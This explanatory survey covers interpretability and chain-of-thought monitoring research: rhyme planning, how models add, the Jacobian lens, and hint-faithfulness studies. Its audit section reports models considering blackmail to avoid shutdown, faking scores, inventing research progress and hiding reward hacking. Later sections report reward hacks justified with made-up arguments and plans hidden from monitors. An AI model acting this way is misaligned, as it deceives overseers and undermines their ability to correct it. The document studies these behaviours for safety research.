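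Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the Claude result on four small open models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the newline's entire state at every layer with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Injecting a word at the newline nearly always made it the first word of the next line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude finding generalizes, not as a refutation. The results also suggest caution about treating steering that works at only one position as evidence of a plan. Steering worked at just one position in these models, as it had in Claude, but that position was right next to the word being predicted, where steering can change the output directly without any plan.

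The sceptical reading fits small models and most open models well. The clearest exceptions are Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 70B is larger than Gemma but is not among them, so size can't be the whole explanation. Training may matter too. Hanna and Ameisen point out that during ordinary training the text always supplies the correct earlier words, so a model never has to continue from a bad lead-in it wrote itself. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model on its own text, might favour planning more strongly.

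### 36 + 59 by two routes

For the second case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and it answered "95". To find out what each feature did, they recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed two main parallel paths.

One path works out the rough size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

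Only the two paths together identify the answer. The last-digit path favours 85, 95 and 105 equally, the rough path favours numbers around 92, and 95 is the only number that fits both well. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, since anything between 90 and 100 would pick out 95. The model also doesn't need to carry a one from 6 + 9 into the tens column, as in the school method, because the rough path estimates the whole sum, which already includes that extra ten.

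The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and the model had to predict the end, minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is the expected change, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and it shows that the model uses the feature.

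A sum can also be an intermediate step in a longer calculation. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing "9". But other features detect that the expression continues, and the model uses the 9 to compute 27 without writing the 9 itself.

### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, published a month before the Claude study, started from how models represent the numbers themselves. They used GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the state for a number a is approximately

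h_a = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first entry is the number itself. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. The matrix C maps these nine entries to the full width of the hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a helix because a line and a circle together trace out a spiral.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59 it works out like this:

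| Dial | 36 | 59 | Sum of the angles | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the dial for T = 10 they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit reliable. The last dial then gives the approximate size, much like the two paths in Claude. The plain number in the first entry can distinguish 95 from 195, which have the same position on every dial.

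In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last token. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into scores for the possible answers. As a test, the researchers replaced a number's real state with the nine-entry approximation. At the best layer, patching in the approximation raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state and 3.09 for an approximation built from powers of a.

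On division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the state with the same number of entries, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. An earlier study by Nikankin and colleagues (2024) concluded that models add using many separate rules of thumb, each handled by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may be compatible, since a rule such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5" could get its inputs from the dial for T = 10. These experiments used other models, so they can't show whether Claude represents numbers on a helix.

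### The school method as an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for 36 + 59 in an ordinary conversation, with a one-word answer, and it replied "95". When they asked how it had got that, Claude said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. But this was not the method it had used. When they traced the "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before, for rough size and for the last digit.

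The likely reason is that the model learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence. Its training text contains many explanations of sums by people who were taught to carry the one, but none of how a transformer adds, so a model that predicts this text well will explain addition as people do. For the sums themselves, training favored any change to the weights that made the right number more likely, whether or not the resulting computation matched those explanations. This produced the two paths.

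So the mismatch is not evidence that the model intended to mislead. To infer intent, we would want signs that the model represented its actual method and gave a false account anyway. Lindsey and colleagues' simpler interpretation is that the model has an ability it has no insight into. They asked the model about only one sum, and their stand-in for the model could have missed a carrying step, though the two paths are enough to produce the answer without one.

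Claude's explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and a reader can use it to check the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model computed that answer. The model wrote the explanation after the answer, when it could no longer affect the result. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, the carried one could have become part of the computation.

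## Reading unspoken words in a model's middle layers

Attribution graphs, which showed how Claude adds 36 and 59, take a lot of work for each prompt. The logit lens takes far less, but it is unreliable outside the later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) corrected this fault in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It takes a hidden state and lists the words that the state makes the model more likely to output, either next or later on.

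### From a small nudge to a list of words

A tiny change to the hidden state at one layer and one token passes up through the remaining layers, and through attention to later tokens, shifting the final states at that token and the later ones. As long as the change is tiny, the shift is proportional to it, so a single matrix, called the Jacobian, can describe the effect. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final state changes as one number in the middle state changes.

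The Jacobian is different for every prompt and position. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, then averaged over the passages, over every starting position t and over every position t' from t onwards:

J_l = average of ∂h_(final,t') / ∂h_(l,t)

They do this once per model and get one matrix for each layer l. To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then treat the result as if it had come from the last layer. They rescale it to a standard size (norm), apply the output matrix W_U and turn the scores into probabilities:

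lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The logit lens is the same formula without J_l. A toy example shows why this matrix matters. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" in the first of two numbers and "eight" in the second, while the output matrix uses the first number to score "eight" and the second to score "spider". For the state (2, 0.5), the logit lens reverses the scores, giving "eight" 2 and "spider" 0.5. If the later layers swap the two numbers, J_l swaps them too, so "spider" scores 2.

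Averaging over many prompts reduces effects that depend on one particular prompt. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a nudge towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, but only because this prompt is about the number of legs. Imagine ten prompts in which the nudge always raises the score of "spider" by 1 but raises the score of "8" by 1 in only one of them. The average is 1 for "spider" and 0.1 for "8", so the lens connects the direction of the nudge with "spider".

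The tuned lens, an older method, also fits a matrix to each layer, plus a constant, but trains them to predict the model's final output. It therefore predicts the answer well but is poor at showing the steps that lead to it. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated middle step "Mars", the J-lens lists "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens lists "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where 100 is the final layer. The logit lens also finds "Mars", but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah".

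Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between training a predictor and measuring the effect of a tiny nudge in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. The predictor learns everything that tends to follow from a state, including results that later layers still have to compute. The nudge is too small to set off that extra processing, so its effect reflects what the state already contains.

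Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known middle step. The J-lens recovered the most steps on all six, though its lead over the logit lens on two-hop questions was modest. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but that is not a drawback for finding unspoken words. The explainer *J-Space* describes a small test on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens listed "spiders" at layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

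### The J-space

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the direction the lens associates with that token. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in the state, so some mixture of them can reproduce almost any state. To get a useful definition, Gurnee and colleagues limit the J-space to states that can be made by adding up a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Any real state is then the sum of a J-space component, which is the closest such mixture, and a remainder.

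The study uses 25 vectors because, in the middle layers, adding more typically improves the match no more than adding random directions does. The component built from these vectors never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the states. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they name concepts that often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they just predict the next token.

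Twenty-five active words usually represent far fewer than 25 ideas. After the model reads one animal in a list, the J-lens also shows related words that haven't appeared yet, and after a few animals it shows nearly all 80 words in the family. Together, these words seem to represent the category. When the words in the list are unrelated, only about six of them are present at any point, counting all the middle layers together, and one or two at any single layer.

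The J-space can also contain a calculation unrelated to the text the model is writing. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher layers, and finally the rest of "crookedly". The copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation. When the prompt told the model not to think about a concept, the concept appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it. It appeared less often when the prompt said it was irrelevant.

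### Swapping a spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses the words in these lists, the researchers swap them. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They estimate how much of each vector the state contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the state alone:

c = V⁺h,  h' = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two amounts, and σ swaps them. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant" ends up with 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Making this swap at every token changed the model's answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6.

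On 50 two-hop questions like this one, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet, swapping the middle step took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contains a little of "8" and that swapping it changes the answer directly, because both swaps should then work at the same layers.

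A similar swap changed a rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." At the start of the second line, the lens already listed "fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned rhyme had therefore influenced the word before it, which Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning.

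The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it answers correctly with 49. The number 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came only in the last few layers. The researchers then changed each value using vectors made from average states, not from the lens. Changing 21 affected the answer only around layer 71, and changing 42 only around layer 79, so the lens had identified the right layers.

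The lens showed more of the calculation in Sonnet 4.5, listing "doubled" between 21 and 42. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Replacing 42 with 63 also gave 70 (63 + 7), but replacing 21 with 63 gave 133 (63 × 2 + 7), because the 63 still had to be doubled. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition apparently happens outside the J-space.

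These swaps show that J-lens vectors can redirect an answer, but the model might also carry the middle step in other directions that matter just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues made a probe for each middle step without using the lens. The probe for China, for example, was the average state over various prompts that imply China, minus the average over all the middle steps. They split each probe into its J-space part, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, and the remainder. They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop questions.

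| What they swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The last row suggests how the remainder had its effect in the third row. Later layers could use the remainder to work out the new concept and write it back into the J-space. When the researchers blocked this, most of the effect disappeared. The model's answers to these questions therefore seem to depend mostly on the small part of the state that lines up with words.

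The best evidence for multi-step reasoning in the J-space comes from Claude. Nanda and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with weaker results. The multilingual tests worked, but on two-hop questions, swapping the answer's vector always worked better than swapping the middle step's. Swapping the vector for France might therefore work only because it is related to the vector for Paris. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included too many such related pairs. The rhyme and arithmetic tests also failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

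### Line breaks and fluent Spanish

The model also uses a great deal of information that doesn't pass through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with two sets of passages. In one, they swapped the language of the passage, for example from Spanish to French. In the other, which had lines of roughly equal length, they swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

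| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway (a French sentence is inserted) | Yes | Yes |
| Say how long the lines are | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
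| Continue the text with line breaks | breaks at about the right place | breaks at the same place |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four language tasks, but the swap had an effect only when the model had to name the language or work something out from it. When the model was just continuing the lines, the lens showed no numbers, although the model must have tracked the line length to break them correctly. The lens can therefore show a word the model isn't using and miss information that it is using.

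The researchers also removed the J-space more broadly by deleting the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest range, performance on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero. Multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage were almost unaffected. Performance on translation, summarization, analogies and sonnet writing fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

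On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the damage was much smaller when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise carry in the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore overstates the damage when it says the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

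Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need the J-space automatic, but they can't predict which tasks these will be. Recalling facts was automatic on the multiple-choice questions, but performance fell sharply on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself.

### What the lens showed in safety audits

A model can recognise that it is being tested, or fake a result, without writing anything about it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such cases using a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

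They then removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds. This suggests that suspecting a test contributed to the good behaviour. Nanda points out a simpler explanation, that the effect could come at least partly through the written reasoning. Removing the vector for a word makes the model less likely to write it, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may go on to act differently.

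In another audit, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented research progress instead. Within the fabricated results, the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate it. Someone reading only the reply could easily have missed this, and Nanda considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses.

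The words can also mislead. In an audit of Opus 4.6, a tool returned a wrong value and the model replaced it with the right one without saying so. The lens listed "hiding", but it did so before the wrong value arrived. The researchers attributed the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Other cases are harder to explain innocently. When the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, the lens listed "manipulation" while the model typed the false numbers.

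Researchers can test the lens on models with deliberately implanted faults, because they already know what the fault is. One such model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. At the start of its responses to 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly", which it almost never showed for a normal model. But these words had already appeared when the model had only been trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning rewarded it for cheating, so they may partly reflect what the model had read.

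A second model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this. Even when the user asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, the lens listed "reward" and "bias", which the logit lens missed. Nanda finds this case more impressive, but warns that such training tends to make a model represent the topic it was trained on in every context. Nobody has measured how often the lens gives false positives on ordinary models.

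Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change the J-space through training. They reasoned that if a model works with words it could say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during 10,000 tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it only on the replies. They then asked it for progress reports in 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug, without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score was 0.07, down from 0.25 before the training. Removing 176 vectors for words such as "honestly" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test of deception, removing such vectors undid only part of the improvement.

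### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens can show only single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, so it appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". On two-hop questions, the lens found far fewer of the middle steps when they took several tokens to write.

To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it without using it. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages and found the direction that best separates them from the states before other words. They used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the model's answer changed from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the model's eventual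 answer instead of the intermediate step.

Nanda's group found an unexpected benefit in Qwen's vocabulary, which has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". This token appeared in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences, such as a line that might be part of a poem. Pushing the model's states away from this token and three similar ones made it miss more puns. This preliminary result suggests that a model may represent a step, such as "work out what this means", that no single English token expresses.

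Vocabulary may also explain some of the failed swaps. In one experiment, the researchers swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, while swaps between numbers never worked. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

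The larger gap is that at least 90 percent of the variance lies outside the J-space. Much of it seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping, but it also includes information the model acts on, such as line lengths. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misbehaving model. A harmful behavior that training had reinforced often enough might run without the J-space, as line breaking does.

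Three researchers at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research and one at Rethink Priorities question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that its representations are unusually available to the rest of the model, but think many separate mechanisms might make them so. The J-lens looks for vectors with widespread effects on the output, so it's unsurprising that those it finds are influential. Gurnee and colleagues borrow the phrase "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

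### Turning a state into a sentence

A list containing "user", "dose" and "danger" doesn't show how the words are related. Three other methods describe a state in sentences. Patchscopes, which Biran and colleagues used to find bridge entities, copies the state into another prompt and lets the model continue the text. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about a state. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses one model to describe the state in words and another to try to rebuild the state from the description alone.

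All three can express relationships that a word list can't. They also take more computation and add a new risk, that a language model can produce a fluent but false description. With Patchscopes, the model may continue the new prompt with something merely plausible. Researchers can test an activation oracle on questions with known answers, but that doesn't guarantee its accuracy on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a model intends to deceive.

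An NLA has a built-in check, since the second model can't rebuild the state from a description that leaves out too much. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that the two models train together and can adapt to each other's errors. The first might write "the user is Russian" for every message about vodka, and the second would learn to turn those words back into the right numbers, so the rebuilt state would be accurate even if the description were false.

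Their own experimental version, the oracle lens, reduces this risk by training the rebuilding model first, then freezing it. In the blackmail scenario, where the J-lens gave "black", the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". On average it accounted for 31 percent of the variance in Haiku 4.5's states, after a rescaling that evens out their directions. This is considerably less than an NLA achieves, so although the oracle lens's descriptions may be better grounded, they may also omit more.

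Researchers can check a description more directly by testing a prediction derived from it. If the description is that the model suspects a test, it should appear more often when researchers push the states towards "this is a test", and less often when they rewrite the prompt to look like real use. Researchers ran both checks in the NLA study, and Gurnee and colleagues repeated them with a simple J-lens score based on "fictional" and "simulation". The score rose and fell with the push in all six sets of tests. More realistic prompts lowered it in all eleven sets, with statistically significant drops in eight.

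Gurnee and colleagues also compared two methods, NLA and the J-lens, on the same states. Of about 94,000 states from audits of Opus 4.6, NLA flagged 198 as showing an unspoken suspicion that the model was being tested. The researchers compared these with 594 unflagged states. A randomly chosen flagged state had a higher J-lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 85 percent of the time. The agreement supports both methods, but they could share errors. Nanda notes that both rely on how the model represents tokens.

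The two methods disagreed about a message in which a user wrote in English, late at night, about drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room. The model replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing specifically Russian at those early tokens. An automated investigator that relied on the J-lens therefore lost points in a comparison of the methods, but the answer key came from the NLA study. Patching could provide independent evidence. Researchers could replace the states before "vodka" with states from a similar message that received an English reply, and see whether the model still answers in Russian.

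## Hints that change an answer but go unmentioned in the reasoning

The J-lens, like probes and patching, requires access to a model's internal numbers. Without that access, researchers can still show that a chain of thought leaves something out. They plant a hint in a question, confirm that it changed the answer, and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that favours an option the model didn't choose, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Under the scoring rule described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), only questions on which the model switches to the hinted option count, and each scores 1 if the reasoning mentions the hint and 0 if it doesn't.

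Suppose a researcher does this with 200 questions that have four options each:

| What the model does when the hint is present | Questions |
|---|---|
| Keeps its original answer | 130 |
| Switches to the hinted option and mentions the hint | 15 |
| Switches to the hinted option without mentioning the hint | 45 |
| Switches to one of the other two options | 10 |

The model switched to the hinted option 60 times and mentioned the hint in 15 of those cases, so its faithfulness rate is 25 percent. The 130 unchanged answers don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. Models don't always give the same answer twice, and the last row shows that this one switched about 5 times to each of the two options without a hint. About 5 of the 60 switches to the hinted option would probably have happened anyway. Excluding those leaves 15 mentions in 55 cases, or 27 percent.

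The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added a bias to the prompt, for example by giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern or by attributing an answer to an expert. The bias systematically changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations never mentioned it.

### What Claude and R1 left out

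In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Developers train such models to reason at length before they answer, which might make their reasoning more complete. The researchers used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, metadata that contained the answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there.

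According to Anthropic's summary, Claude mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and R1 did so 39 percent of the time. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hints was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. The models also tended to mention hints less often on harder questions.

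Chen and colleagues tested whether more training would make Claude mention the hints more often. They trained it on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding correct final answers, and expected that a model that relied more on its written reasoning would also put more of its reasons there. The rate of mentioning hints rose at first, by 63 percent of its starting value on one set of questions and 41 percent on another. It then levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 20 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

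*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examined this kind of training in several model families and found that the benefit depends heavily on the training data. Diverse data and instruction-following examples mattered a lot, while extremely hard problems added almost nothing over problems of medium difficulty.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. The models learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, the model must choose which of four things increases the risk of cancer. The hint points to fish, and the model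 writes a long argument for fish. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not favour mentioning the hint.

Other models mention such hints more often. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The rate at which they mentioned hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate was lowest for hints that made an answer look like the model's own earlier one, at 35.5 percent, and next lowest for users' opinions, at 53.9 percent.

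These percentages also depend on how mentions are identified. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that stated a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Differences of a few points between models in separate studies are therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

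Whether a supervisor learns about a hint also depends on which text they can see. Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

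A model can leave a hint out of its reasoning without trying to hide it. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several ways a hint might act. It might cause one illogical step that the model would otherwise have rejected, or it might slightly bias many sentences, none of which would look wrong by itself. In the second case, the model might have no more insight into the hint's influence than Claude had into its method for adding 36 and 59. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems right for reasoning that reports the steps the model took but not everything that influenced them. The claim is harder to accept for the argument about fish, where the written steps could hardly have produced the answer without the hint.

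### Hints that take arithmetic

All of these hints give the answer away, so a model can follow one just by copying a letter, without writing anything about it. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Emmons and colleagues (2025) based the main reply to the hint experiments on it, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguished reasoning that justifies an answer the model already has from reasoning the model needs to find the answer. If using a hint takes more computation than one forward pass allows, the model has to do some of that computation in the text, where a supervisor can see it.

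*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues and repeats it on more models. The experiment uses two kinds of hint. The simple hint is a wrong answer in the metadata around a GPQA question. The complex hint is a rule, for example that the correct answer is the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. Since X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. Emmons and colleagues found that Gemini models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. The models followed the complex hint barely more often than they would have chosen the same option by chance, and when they did follow it, they often worked it out in writing.

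Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They gave each model only questions it could usually answer unaided, because a model that is stuck may take any hint. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, this filter cut the rate of following complex hints roughly in half. They measured how often a model followed the hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference was positive in every model, ranging from 3 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 to 38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 5 points in GPT-5.5. The largest was 17 points in Qwen3.5-122B, which had received a different kind of complex hint. Opus 4.8 followed complex hints fairly often but almost always showed the calculation.

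So the finding isn't limited to Gemini. The reason is less clear, as Dhoot and colleagues point out. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because writing out the calculation makes it less likely to use the result. Nearly all the models decoded the hints correctly when asked to do only that and allowed to reason in writing, yet they mostly didn't follow the hints openly, so the second explanation seems more likely.

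The difficulty of the question is separate from the difficulty of the hint. A harder science question doesn't make a letter in the metadata harder to copy. It may only make the model less confident in its own answer and more likely to use the hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports lower monitorability on harder tasks, and Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency, but this isn't necessarily evidence against Emmons and colleagues.

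Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode a hint. They subtracted the model's accuracy when it had to answer at once from its accuracy with reasoning. A model that is always right with reasoning and guesses among four options without it scores 0.75. They tested five kinds of hint, and scores varied widely between models. Most models could solve small elimination puzzles at once, but gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning, and so did OLMo 3 32B on all but the easiest. Most models needed written reasoning for hints such as (381 × 350) mod 4. On these, GPT-5.5 scored between 0.44 and 0.56, and Opus 4.8 scored at most 0.12. Opus may not have multiplied the numbers, since the remainder depends only on their last two digits.

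Models followed hints without mentioning them no more often when they could decode the hint silently than when they could not. The rate was at most 30 percent for every combination of model and kind of hint, though this may partly reflect how seldom models followed these hints. Still, a model's need to write out its reasoning was a poor predictor of whether it left a hint unmentioned, and the models often showed calculations they could have omitted.

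### Having to write and tending to write

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues distinguish two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be useful: the necessity to think out loud and the propensity to do so.

The argument from necessity has three steps. First, the most severe harms, such as an AI system secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long planning. Second, long planning requires working memory, and a transformer has to pass any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps through written tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later quantified this limit as opaque serial depth. Third, models learn from human writing, so they tend to use those tokens with their ordinary meanings. If all three steps hold, a model can't carry out such a plan without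 writing some of it in words a supervisor can understand.

Each step of this argument could fail. Some harmful actions take little thought, particularly when people already trust a system with important tasks. Deleting a backup, for example, may take a single command. Models may learn to do more work between written tokens, or developers may adopt architectures that allow long reasoning outside the text. Training could also change what the tokens mean to the model. Even if none of this happens, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues note that the visible part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. For instance, an agent that has to write down the 40 steps it needs to move a set of files could still leave out why it is moving them.

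The claim about propensity is weaker, namely that models tend to reason in the open even when they don't have to. This tendency has let supervisors catch models writing things like "Let's hack" before they cheat. It helps only if training hasn't taught the model to keep such thoughts out of the text and the model isn't trying to hide them. A supervisor learns something from a written plan to cheat whether or not the model needed to write it, but learns much less from finding none, because a model that could have planned silently may have done so. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the past success of monitoring came from necessity and how much from propensity.

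Most hint experiments measure a model's propensity to mention a hint, since it never needs to write about a simple hint to use it. According to OpenAI, models might be open by default because reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't punish anything in the reasoning, so they have no incentive to censor it. This also suggests that developers could destroy that openness by training on the reasoning itself. The safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that put pressure directly on the reasoning text. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out silently rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

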